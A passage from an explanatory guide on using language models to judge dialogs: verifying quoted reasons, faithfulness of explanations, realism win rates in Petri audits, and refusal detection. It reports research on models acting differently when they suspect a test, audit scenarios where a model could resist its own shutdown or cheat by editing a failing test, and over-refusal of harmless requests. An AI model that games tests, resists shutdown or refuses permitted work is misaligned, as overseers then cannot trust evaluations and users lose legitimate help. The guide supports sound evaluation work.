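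A convincing reason can also come with a wrong score. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two human raters reviewed three language models' evaluations of school science materials. For earth science, the raters agreed with about 65% of the scores and 86% of the reasons. So in at least a fifth of cases, a rater accepted the reason but not the score. Asking people whether a judge's reason makes sense would therefore overstate the judge's accuracy. It is safer to have them score the dialog themselves before they see what the judge wrote.

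A researcher on Huang and colleagues' study reviewed GPT-5's one-sentence justifications and used them to list the typical faults of each of the four chatbots it judged, such as a storage total of 348 terabytes that should have been about 148. Such a list is useful for deciding what to fix, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the justifications were accurate. They report agreement only on the verdicts. One of the researchers scored 80 of GPT-5's judgements by hand, 20 for each chatbot, and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 cases and on staying on topic in 75.

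### Catching an invented quotation

Suppose the support team asks a judge whether the agent refused anything in a ten-turn call. The template numbers the turns and requires a quotation and turn number before the verdict. In the call, the agent asks for a customer number in turn 4, the caller gives it in turn 5, and the agent confirms the new address in turn 8. The judge answers yes and gives this reason: "In turn 12, the agent said 'I can't change the address until you verify your account', which declines the caller's request."

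The reason is plausible, because support agents say this kind of thing all the time. But the call has no turn 12.

A short program can catch the error without using another language model:

1. Look up the cited turn. If it doesn't exist, the reason fails.
2. Check that the right person is speaking in that turn.
3. Search the turn for the quoted words, ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation.

Here the reason fails at step 1. If the judge had attributed the same words to turn 4, the reason would have failed at step 3. SDialog doesn't number the turns by default, so its users would need to number them or search the whole call for the quotation.

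When a reason fails the check, a person can read the call. The team shouldn't automatically change the verdict to no, since the agent may have refused something elsewhere in the call. The team can also report how many reasons failed.

A reason can pass all three steps and still be wrong. If the agent says "I can't hear you very well" in turn 2 and the judge cites this as a refusal, the program will find the quoted words in turn 2. The program also won't detect the omission if the judge quotes a real refusal in turn 4 but leaves out turn 6, where the agent changes its mind and agrees.

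### Did the stated reason lead to the verdict?

A reason is faithful if it reflects what led the judge to its verdict. Even a reason that quotes the dialog accurately may cite something that had no effect on the verdict. Suppose a transcript includes a line naming the model that generated it, and the judge labels the dialog synthetic because the customer's sentences are too complete. The team removes the line, and the judge now labels the same dialog real, citing the customer's natural way of speaking. Removing the model's name changed the verdict, but neither reason mentioned the name.

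Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran experiments of this kind. They write X for the text, C for an irrelevant cue such as a label, and r for the verdict. If the cue has no influence,

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

If the judge responds only to the text, the probability of each verdict is the same with and without the cue, and its reasons shouldn't change systematically either. A judge that fails this test is responding to something else, though passing it doesn't rule out unfaithful reasons.

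Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries, which in most experiments were paraphrases with the same content. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of summarising program. In one experiment, the judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then saw the correct labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict and a brief reason changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries stayed the same.

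The labels also affected the judges' written reasons even when the verdict stayed the same. Compared with a test without labels, the wording leaned towards the label in about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's. For the other three models, the figure was 10% or less.

Tapwal and colleagues reduced the problem by making the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score from those notes alone, without editing them. With this method, verdicts changed in only 5% to 22% of cases after the labels were corrected. Part of the improvement probably came from ties. Without labels, these judges rated 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs as equal, while the judges that gave brief reasons almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but the method might help less with calls that really differ.

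A third method told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. It did worse than asking for a brief reason when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Its explanations favoured the padded version 48% to 70% of the time, compared with 30% to 55% for brief reasons and 15% to 26% for locked notes. This is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning because the printed template puts the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may not have written any analysis first.

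The study gives no confidence intervals, and its small models judged summaries rather than dialogs, so its percentages won't carry over to a current model judging phone calls. The basic problem isn't limited to small models, though. Tapwal and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report that found reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers. So reading a judge's hidden reasoning, where a provider allows it, may not reveal the cause either.

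Changing the dialog tests a stated reason more directly. If the judge labels a call synthetic and gives the customer's lack of hesitation as the reason, the team can add a few hesitations and run the judge again several times. If it still answers "synthetic" but now cites the customer's vocabulary instead, the missing hesitations did not decide the verdict.

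## Can a judge tell whether a dialog is realistic?

A language model can tell whether a dialog is realistic only up to a point. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave language models 557 pairs of conversations, each pairing one between two people with one between a person and a chatbot. The best model picked out the human conversation 78% of the time, but only 59% of the time when the chatbot had instructions to play a particular character. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 59% result is more relevant to simulated customers, because they always play a character.

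The support team also has to define "realistic", because a judge's answer about the same call can change with the wording of the question.

### What "realistic" can mean

In its weakest sense, "realistic" means that a dialog reads smoothly. Almost every current model writes fluently, so a judge that rewards fluency will pass nearly every dialog.

It is harder to judge whether the events could happen in that setting. *ToolWeave* (Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues, 2026) describes how methods for generating training dialogs can produce implausible events. A method might link a tool that opens support tickets to one that cancels movie tickets, just because both use a field called `ticket_id`. The resulting dialog could still be in perfect English. More than half of the dialogs from earlier methods also contained tool inputs that neither the user nor a previous tool had supplied. A judge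 needs the tool calls to detect such inputs, but SDialog gives its judges only the spoken turns by default.

A judge that reads one dialog at a time can't tell whether a set of simulated calls is typical of real customers. One patient caller who explains everything in order is plausible, but a set of 200 such callers isn't. *MirrorBench* found this kind of mismatch on QULAC, a collection of short exchanges in which users clarify what they are searching for. Its judge gave simulated users played by Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly the highest possible realism scores, yet every simulated user had a less varied vocabulary than the real ones. The vocabulary measures are rough, however, because the texts are so short.

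Simple counts can reveal differences between real and simulated dialogs without a judge. The toolkit from Burdisso and colleagues measures how often speakers hesitate ("um", "hmm"), how many turns are minimal replies such as "yeah" or "okay", and how long the turns are. For example, 4% of the words in real calls might be hesitations, while the simulated calls have almost none. Matching counts are weak evidence of realism, though, because a team could get them by telling the model to say "um" more often.

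In the strictest sense, a dialog is realistic if a judge can't tell it from a record of a real one. This depends on the judge, because a program that analyses word statistics may detect a simulated dialog that fools a person. It also depends on what counts as real. A mystery shopper's call to a support line really took place, but it was a test, so a judge should flag it when looking for tests but not when looking for machine-generated text.

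### What a score means without real calls

If SDialog's yes/no realism judge accepts 82% of the simulated calls, the simulation may be good or the judge may be lenient. In *MirrorBench*, when GPT-4o played the user, GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges answered yes about 96% to 98% of the time, while the other judges did so about 79% to 82% of the time. A different judge might therefore have accepted 97% of the same calls.

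Running the same judge on real calls exposes this kind of leniency. But if it accepts 82% of both the real and the simulated calls, that shows only that this judge found no difference between them, and another judge still might.

An average score can be even harder to interpret. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test of the AI) to 10 (certainly a real user). The scores for real transcripts clustered towards both ends of the scale, and the model sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. With a judge like this, the team would need the spread of scores for both real and simulated calls as well as the averages.

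The real calls should also resemble the simulated ones in topic and length. Kissane and colleagues hid one simulated transcript among many real ones and asked the judge to find it. In its reasoning, the judge mentioned that the simulated transcript was much longer than the rest, which has little to do with realism. Similarly, if the support team's real calls were all about lost passwords and its simulated calls were all about billing addresses, a judge could separate them by topic alone.

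### The realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues therefore preferred to show the judge one simulated and one real transcript and ask it to rank them by realism. They repeated this with many real transcripts and calculated the realism win rate:

win rate = pairs in which the judge ranks the simulated transcript as more realistic / all pairs

The target is therefore 50%, the rate for a judge that is guessing.

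In their main experiment, Kissane and colleagues ran 50 simulated Petri audits of a coding assistant. The auditor model asked the assistant to make a failing test pass without editing it, but the test contained a condition that no correct code could satisfy. They wanted to see whether the assistant would cheat by editing the test. They compared each audit with 25 real sessions in which one of the researchers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

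Petri's auditor normally invents the whole setting, including the assistant's standing instructions, its tools and the files it works on. Audits made this way had an average win rate of 4.6%. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real instructions, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt, the win rate rose to 32.8%. The judge still picked the real session about two times in three.

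The greater realism did not significantly change how often the tested model, also Sonnet 4.5, cheated. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain that it is, or isn't, being tested. Audits with a win rate of 32.8% may not be convincing enough to reveal such a change.

A win rate also depends on how good the judge is. A weak judge guesses more often and pushes the rate towards 50%, which makes the simulation look better. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 differed greatly in how well they recognised audits, so win rates from different judges aren't comparable.

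### What gives a simulation away

In its written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 often described the coding audits as "too clean". It did so much less often when the audits used real material, and it also cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. But it reported slightly more inconsistencies between tool results, probably because the auditor had a more complicated setting to keep track of.

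Real material helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one audit, the tested model learned that a newer model would replace it and had a chance to prevent its own shutdown. The audit's win rate against a varied set of real transcripts was close to 0%, even with real material. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

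The judge was part of the problem. Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, and it usually rated ordinary coding sessions as more realistic than conversations with harmful requests. Both were real, so the judge was treating harmfulness as a sign that a transcript was fake. Gemini 3 Pro did this less. A judge of simulated support calls could make the same mistake, rejecting an abusive call because it is unpleasant, even if real customers are just as abusive.

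A companion post, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, tested whether the user's wording made the audits seem unrealistic. It covers audits for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The researchers gave the auditor a tool that wrote user messages in the style of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They compared the audits with 25 real WildChat conversations whose users were in unusual or vulnerable situations.

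When the judge saw only the first message, the tool raised the win rate from 23% to 47%, which is close to chance. The win rate for whole conversations did not improve. In its reasoning, the judge cited unrealistic user behavior in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but it still cited harmful content and a tidy storyline. In one example, it wrote that people in a real mental health crisis rarely follow "such a neat narrative arc".

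A judge's reasons can be misleading, as Tapwal and colleagues' experiments with labels showed. As a check, the post also counts the reasons the judge gave when it mistook a real conversation for the audit. In those cases the judge still often cited harmful content but rarely mentioned a tidy storyline. This suggests that a tidy storyline does distinguish audits from ordinary conversations, while harmful content makes the judge more likely to call either one an audit.

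A simulated support call can be unrealistic as a whole even if every line seems realistic on its own. For example, the customer states the problem, answers each question in turn, accepts the solution and says goodbye. Real callers also forget their customer number, bring up an old complaint halfway through, or hang up.

### Changing the order of the transcripts

In spring 2026, other researchers tested how robust the win rate is. They used ten Petri transcripts, five from a shutdown-resistance scenario and five from a scheming scenario, and ten real WildChat conversations about complex technical tasks. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each judge compared every simulated transcript with every real one six times, three with the simulated transcript presented first and three with it second, for a total of 300 comparisons per scenario.

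Both judges were more likely to call a simulated transcript realistic when it came second. This is position bias, a tendency to favour an item because of where it appears in the prompt. In one pair, Sonnet 4.5 described the same transcript as a constructed test when it came first and as genuine research when it came second.

The researchers also had the judges rate each transcript on its own from 0 to 10, three times, and averaged the ratings. They used these averages to calculate how often the simulated transcript should win. The ranges in the table cover the two scenarios.

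| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in win rate between first and second place | 30 to 43 points | 7 to 9 points |
| Win rate predicted from single ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Win rate in pairs, with both orders balanced | 28% to 45% | 4.4% to 7% |

Balancing the order means showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results. For example, if simulated calls win 20% of the time when shown first and 60% when shown second, the balanced rate is 40%. A team that always put the simulated call second would report 60% and might conclude that its calls were more convincing than real ones.

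Balancing does not explain the gap between the second and third rows. When Sonnet 4.5 rated the transcripts separately, every real one had a higher average rating than every simulated one, so the prediction is that it would choose the simulated transcript in 0% of pairs. When it compared them in pairs, it chose the simulated one up to 45% of the time. A team that saw only the 45% would think Sonnet 4.5 could barely tell the team's simulations from real conversations.

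Neither method is clearly more trustworthy. A single rating seems closer to the situation of a model under test, which is given only its own conversation. But Kissane and colleagues found that judges giving single ratings sometimes labelled real sessions as tests, and that the ratings clustered around a few values, which makes small improvements hard to detect. A team can use both methods and report any disagreement.

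Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge behind the rise from 4.6% to 32.8%, and its order effect is larger than that rise. The improvement is probably genuine, though the exact percentages are less certain. An order effect would cancel out if both kinds of audit went through the same ordering. The audits with real material also got better single ratings, and the tested model wrote less often in them that it suspected a test.

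The robustness study used only 50 different pairs per scenario, repeated to make 300 comparisons, and both judges were Anthropic models. Still, the order effect appeared again for Sonnet 4.5 when the researchers gave Petri's auditor real material. In a small trial on those transcripts, Opus 4.5 never chose the simulated transcript, even when it was shown second, so there was no order effect to measure.

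### Petri's realism filter

A win rate describes a finished transcript. Petri also has a realism filter that judges the auditor's messages before the tested model sees them. Meridian Labs' *Approvals* explains how it works:

1. The auditor prepares a user message, a tool result or a set of standing instructions.
2. A judge model reads it along with the conversation so far, the tools available to the tested model and the instructions for the scenario.
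3. The judge gives it a score from 0 to 1, according to whether it would reveal to a sophisticated model that it is being tested.
4. If the score is at or above the threshold, the message goes through. Otherwise the auditor gets an explanation of what gave the test away and tries again.

The filter is off by default, and its threshold is 0.6 unless the user changes it. The threshold is a cut-off on the judge's own scale, not a 60% chance that a message would fool someone. Common reasons for a low score include placeholder names such as John Doe, amounts of exactly $100,000, and standing instructions that lack the clutter of real ones.

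When the filter's judge fails to return a valid score, the message goes through. Meridian Labs later extended this rule to judge refusals. This keeps an audit running, but refusals are most likely in harmful scenarios, which judges already tend to rate as suspicious. A team should count the messages that passed without a score before claiming that it filtered all of them. It may also want to specify a separate judge, because by default the auditor model checks its own messages.

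For the second version of Petri, Anthropic tested the filter and rewritten scenarios, separately and together. On Claude models, signs that the model knew it was being tested fell by a median of 37.2% with the filter alone, 21.7% with rewritten scenarios alone, and 47.3% with both. These reductions are relative, so a model that had mentioned a test in 20% of audits would still do so in about 10.5% with both. Anthropic relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning and had no firm evidence about suspicions the models didn't mention.

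The filter can't remove everything suspicious, because the test requires some of it. An audit of whether a model abuses access to secret files has to give it access to secret files. Anthropic wanted the filter to leave such elements alone and catch only avoidable mistakes, such as contradictory tool results, but found that it sometimes rejected too much or too little. Greater realism also made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious. Some models missed them, so a lower rate of misconduct didn't always mean better behavior.

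A filter that judges one message at a time may also miss the tidy storyline that made the sycophancy audits recognizable as audits. Although the filter reads the earlier turns, each new message can be a reasonable next step in a story that is too neat as a whole.

In a newer method, the tested model criticises the auditor's drafts and chooses the most realistic one. The win rate tripled for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but stayed below 50%. The tested model was also the judge, so part of the gain may come from matching that model's preferences. Early checks with other judges also showed improvements.

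### How people compare with models

People are often poor judges of whether a transcript is real. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 500 transcripts from a Turing test, in which a person chats with an unseen partner and decides whether it is human. The people who held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time. A separate group of 109 participants who only read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 36.4%.

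GPT-4 did worse than guessing because it labelled the best chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, as human 70.9% of the time and real people as human only 34.8% of the time. The human readers made the same mistake, labelling that chatbot as human 78% of the time and real people 58.2% of the time. With a judge like this, the support team's realism rate could fall as its simulated customers became more like real ones.

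Newer models are much better at this. The pairs in Hager and colleagues' benchmark come from a later Turing test, in which people questioned a human and a chatbot side by side for five minutes. The table shows how often each judge identified the human.

| Judge | All pairs | Chatbot without a persona | Chatbot with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
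| People | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The persona was an introverted, nerdy college student who was into internet culture. When the chatbot used it, the models did barely better than guessing, and people picked the chatbot as the human about 60% of the time, even though they could ask trick questions. The models only read the transcripts.

GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text from its statistical patterns, did best. It was right 89.4% of the time when given only the turns of the human or chatbot being judged, and the persona made little difference. But it was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time. GPTZero seems to detect the word patterns of modern language models, so its verdict wouldn't help the support team work out what is wrong with a conversation.

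The choice of model matters more than how long it reasons. Opus 4.6 scored 77.9% with the most reasoning and 77.6% with none, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini stayed between 45% and 55%. A team that uses a cheap model to judge thousands of calls may only be getting guesses. A team with enough real calls could train its own detector instead. Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on labelled examples from the benchmark, and it reached 78.5%, about the same as Opus 4.6, which had no training on those examples.

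These results may not apply directly to support calls. The chatbots were older than the best judges, which may have seen similar text in training. There was also only one persona, and the people asking the questions were trying to expose the chatbot, which gave a judge more evidence than an ordinary call about a billing address would.

### When simulated users beat real ones

A higher win rate is not always better, because above 50% the judge is choosing simulated users over real ones more often than not, and the simulation may be moving away from how real users behave.

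In *MirrorBench*, for example, a language model described the user's goal and manner in each real conversation, and a second model then played that user. The assistant's side stayed close to the original conversation, so the simulated and real users faced much the same situation. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which user sounded more human and separately rated, from 0 to 1, how closely the simulated user resembled the real one. The table shows the results for ClariQ, a collection of conversations in which the assistant asks clarifying questions.

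| What the simulated user received | Win rate, GPT-4o as user | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4 as user | Resemblance, GPT-4o as user | Resemblance, Claude Sonnet 4 as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 42% | 62% | 0.228 | 0.213 |
| A topic of 3 to 8 words | 59% | 84% | 0.219 | 0.189 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0.067 | 0.010 |

When given only a topic, both models won more often but resembled the real users slightly less. They sounded like people in general but kept less closely to what the particular user wanted. Claude Sonnet 4 may have favoured dialogs in which it played the user, but that can't explain why GPT-4o's win rate also rose.

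*MirrorBench* also checks its judge by having it compare a real conversation with itself. The win rate should be 50%, and a different result would expose a fault. Unlike Kissane and colleagues' comparisons between real transcripts, this check doesn't show how the judge treats two different real users. The support team could pair different real calls and see which kinds the judge tends to reject.

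### Whose judgement matters

If the aim is to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested, a model's judgement matters most, because the tested model may be able to recognise an audit from a pattern no person would see. The tested model is the natural judge, but it may also suspect that real conversations are tests. A fair target for a harmful scenario is therefore the rate at which the judge accepts real conversations of the same kind as real, which may be well below its rate for ordinary conversations.

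If simulated customers are meant to behave like real ones, people should judge the dialogs, preferably people who know the calls. Someone who has worked on the support line will know that callers rarely have their customer number ready, but the participants in Rathi and colleagues' study had no such experience. A model can still judge most of the dialogs if its scores correlate with people's. In *MirrorBench*, Claude Sonnet 4's resemblance scores had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.70 with those of human annotators who hadn't seen the model's scores, and its pairwise choices had correlations of 0.53 to 0.67.

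Judges may not agree with people that closely on other kinds of dialog. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues compared judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash with people on social conversations among several speakers, and found a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.11 to 0.17. They weren't measuring realism specifically, but realism scores for a simulated family dinner or team meeting would need their own check against human ratings.

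A team can test directly whether simulations predict how its agent will do with real customers. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* uses simulations that start from real chats to forecast how often a model will misbehave in use. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. The support team could similarly run its agent on simulated calls, record how often it fails to verify a customer, and compare that with the rate in the first few hundred real calls.

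## Can a judge tell whether a speaker refused?

A judge can usually recognise a plain refusal of a single request. It does less well when the speaker gives part of the help or offers something else instead, and researchers have hardly tested judges on refusals that develop over several turns. Some errors come from the template, which may mix three questions: whether the speaker declined, whether the answer was harmful, and whether declining was appropriate. The answers can differ, as these examples from the support line show.

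| What the agent does | Did it decline? | Was the answer harmful? | Should it have declined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won't change an address because the caller failed the identity check | Yes | No | Yes |
| Won't explain a charge on the caller's own bill | Yes | No | No |
| Changes the address of a caller who failed the check | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the charge | No | No | No |

A judge can decide from the transcript alone whether the agent refused, but it also needs the company's rules to decide whether the agent should have.

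Ready-made refusal judges differ in what they measure. Arize's *Refusal*, a documentation page for software that monitors language models, describes a judge that labels each reply "refused" or "answered" and treats neither as better. The refusal evaluator in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, checks for inappropriate refusals. AVISE, a tool for testing models, has a refusal detector described as finding correct refusals, but its code searches for phrases such as "I cannot", which can't show whether a refusal was correct.

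A team can badly misjudge an agent if it measures only how often the agent refuses harmless requests, or only how often it gives harmful answers to toxic prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four safety benchmarks and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two rates. On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 41% of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the toxic prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B stayed below 1% on both.

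### What phrase lists miss

According to *CompOrca* (2026), most research still detects refusals with the same thirteen fixed phrases from a 2023 paper. Phrase lists are fast and free, and they catch the standard apology followed by "I can't help with that". But they misclassify much of what a support agent might say, such as these invented replies.

| Reply | A list containing "I can't" and "I cannot" | What the agent did |
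|---|---|---|
| "I cannot recommend the family plan highly enough." | Refusal | Recommended a plan |
| "Our billing office normally deals with that." | No refusal | Declined politely |
| "I can't give legal advice, but here is how to dispute the charge." | Refusal | Gave a warning, then helped |
| "Here are your last six bills," when the caller wanted twelve | No refusal | Helped with half of the request |

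A longer list would catch more polite refusals but also produce more false alarms. The fourth reply contains no refusal phrase, so only comparing it with the request shows that something is missing.

A language model can compare what a reply announces with what it delivers if the template specifies that comparison. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tell their judge to go by what the reply delivers, because models often announce a refusal and then help anyway, or agree to help and then don't.

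### Keeping refusal apart from harm

Harm scores can be misleading when the reply is a refusal. Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer* describes this problem in PyRIT, the company's tool for testing AI systems for risks. PyRIT's numeric harm scales tended to give refusals high scores. For example, a refusal to help build a bomb scored higher than the developers wanted, typically because it mentioned building a bomb.

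A privacy scale for support calls could fail in the same way. If the agent says it can't read out another customer's card number, a judge looking for leaked personal data may flag the reply because it contains the words "card number".

PyRIT's remedy is to stack separate checks:

1. If a content filter blocked the reply, the software records a refusal without asking a model.
2. Otherwise, a judge decides only whether the reply is a refusal.
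3. A separate call to a judge rates how harmful the reply is.

An agent can decline to read out a card number and then give its last four digits, so a team should run both the refusal check and the harm rating on any reply that contains more than a refusal.

Some studies put refusal and harm into a single set of labels, which makes their agreement figures harder to interpret. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The judge, GPT-5.2, labelled each answer "safe with refusal", "safe with warning" or "unsafe". Human annotators using the same rubric agreed with it on 97 of 100 randomly chosen answers. That is a good result, but it measures agreement about safety as well as refusal, because an answer with a suitable warning can be safe even if the model did not refuse.

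Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, label more than 7.1 million pairs of prompts and replies as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. For most of the analysis, they merged refusal and safe compliance into one "safe" class. They report that this substantially improved the judges' agreement on borderline replies, but they don't say by how much. The merged class can't be used to count refusals, because it includes both polite refusals and helpful answers.

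With the three original labels, the two judges agreed well on which harmless requests a model had refused (Cohen's kappa was 0.85). The refusal rates they gave the models had a correlation of 0.99. On one benchmark, one judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate at 8.61% and the other at 8.71%. The rates they gave for harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.36, and for Llama 3.1 8B they were 0.11% and 1.12%. Most of these disagreements involved replies with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning before the answer.

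Agreement between judges doesn't establish that the refusal rates are accurate. The audit includes a human check, but the check's figures are impossible as described. One researcher reviewed 50 cases where the judges disagreed, and reportedly agreed with Llama in 47 and with Qwen in 41, a total of 88. If the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, the researcher could agree with at most one judge per case, so the total could not exceed 50.

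### How well judges match people

Li and colleagues provide better evidence. They collected 3,200 replies from 16 models to 200 harmful requests and labelled them in layers: whether the model complied, what reason it gave for declining, and how it phrased the refusal. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies using a codebook, then settled their differences. The judge, GPT-5.5, received instructions adapted from the codebook, along with 25 worked examples that were not among the 100 replies.

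| What the judge labelled | Replies | Same label as the humans | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: full, partial or no compliance | 100 | 95% | 0.857 |
| Reason: none, inability, policy or ethics | 77 | 94% | 0.860 |
| Phrasing: explicit or implicit refusal | 77 | 99% | 0.882 |
| Phrasing: includes an apology | 77 | 97% | 0.925 |
| Phrasing: gives substantive help of another kind | 77 | 83% | 0.605 |
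| Phrasing: suggests a morally better course | 77 | 81% | 0.585 |

The judge was good at telling whether the model complied, but much weaker at recognising when a reply offered other help in place of what the user wanted, which support agents often do. The human raters had helped write the codebook and agreed perfectly with each other on the action and the reason. A team with a shorter template and less practised raters can expect lower agreement.

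Harder examples also lower agreement. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 100 replies, chosen mostly from the kinds that judges were likely to get wrong. Two judges agreed with each other on 89 of them, and their shared verdict matched the researcher's on 81 of those. In seven of the remaining eight, the judges reported a refusal or partial refusal where the researcher saw compliance. If this pattern holds for support calls, judges will tend to overestimate the refusal rate.

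Judging whether a refusal was good is harder still. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two people rated 50 replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 on whether the reply refused but 0.20 on whether it was psychologically well grounded. LLM judges also matched the human ratings well on refusal but less well on grounding.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the replies. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash label replies as complete refusal, partial refusal, no refusal or failure (an irrelevant or nonsensical reply). GPT-4o agreed with the majority label on 85.67% of OLMo 7B's replies and 97.23% of those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

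These percentages measure how often GPT-4o agreed with the majority vote of three judges, not with human labels, and GPT-4o was one of the three. The gap of almost 12 points still suggests that some models' replies are much harder to sort. A support team that checks its judge on calls from one agent should check it again when it switches to another agent.

### Partial help and the wording of the rubric

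Researchers disagree about how to label a reply that declines a request but offers a safe alternative. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) counts it as a refusal. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) puts it in a separate class, "safe help". The two studies would therefore report different refusal rates even for identical replies.

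Gupta and Tanwisuth's study also shows how much the wording of a single rubric matters. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled about 2.5 million replies three times, each time with a differently worded version of the same instructions. It saw only the replies, without the requests. The average kappa between versions was 0.747, and all three versions gave the same label to 75.1% of the replies. They agreed on 62.3% of the replies whose final label was refusal and 48.3% of those whose final label was safe help.

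The three versions were meant to be equivalent, but two of them differed on replies that refuse and then comply, such as when an agent says it isn't supposed to waive late fees and then waives one. One version ranked refusal above compliance for mixed replies, so this reply would be a refusal. The other told the judge to choose compliance when a reply refuses and then provides what the user requested. Those two versions had the lowest kappa of any pair, at 0.725, although the other pairs were only slightly higher.

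One person also labelled 105 replies from three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The final automated labels matched the person's on 18 of the 21 replies the person called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 they called safe help. The other 22 were automatically labelled as compliance (15), refusal (6) or a request for clarification (1). A later review found that the person had also applied the rubric inconsistently, so not all of these disagreements were the judge's mistakes. Overall kappa between the person's labels and the automated ones was 0.564, well below the agreement between the three wordings.

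Requests for clarification need a separate rule. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that evaluations often count them as refusals. When they gave models explicit instructions, their judge labelled 16.5% of replies as refusals and 33.1% as clarifications. Counting the clarifications as refusals would have tripled the refusal rate. The template should make clear that a support agent that asks for a customer number before changing an address isn't refusing.

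Repeated judging can show how many replies are borderline. *CompOrca* collected five labels for each of 4.2 million examples used to train models. All five labels were "noncompliance" for 1.28% of the examples, and the labels were split for another 3.97%, about three times as many. The noncompliance rate is therefore 1.28% if all five labels must agree and 5.25% if one is enough.

### Refusals in other languages

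Good agreement in English doesn't guarantee good agreement in other languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used Gemma 4 31B to label replies in English and five Indian languages. A second judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with it closely on 7,200 replies (kappa 0.88). A native speaker of each Indian language also reviewed 320 of Gemma's labels in that language. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 for four languages but only 0.56 for Telugu, where 46 of the 68 disagreements came from four prompts. A judge that misunderstands a request can repeat the mistake on every reply to it, so a team should check its judge on many different requests as well as many replies.

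In African languages, a poor answer can look like a refusal. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe requests in ten languages. The models often showed what the paper calls incidental non-assistance, failing to help because their replies were incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language. If a judge counts these replies as refusals, a model with very poor Wolof will seem very careful. The paper's judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a separate label for such replies.

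Human reviewers accepted 87% to 96% of that judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. But they saw the labels first, which probably raised agreement. The results also don't cover the other seven languages.

Azime and colleagues chose this judge partly because other models often failed to return a judgement. On unsafe requests in African languages, 71% of Claude Fable 5's judgements and 36% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's failed or were blocked, even after retries, compared with one in 928 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini's failure rate in English was 5%. Leaving out the missing judgements would tilt the sample towards harmless requests, where refusals should be rare.

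### When the agent changes its mind

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single replies to single requests. In a longer dialog, a speaker may refuse at first and comply later, and the verdict then depends on which part of the dialog the judge considers.

Suppose a customer asks for copies of her last twelve bills (turn 1), and the agent says it can't send old bills (turn 2). She explains that her accountant needs them and asks again (turn 3). The agent offers to email the last six and tells her to write to the billing office for the rest (turn 4). She asks for those six (turn 5), and the agent confirms it has sent them (turn 6).

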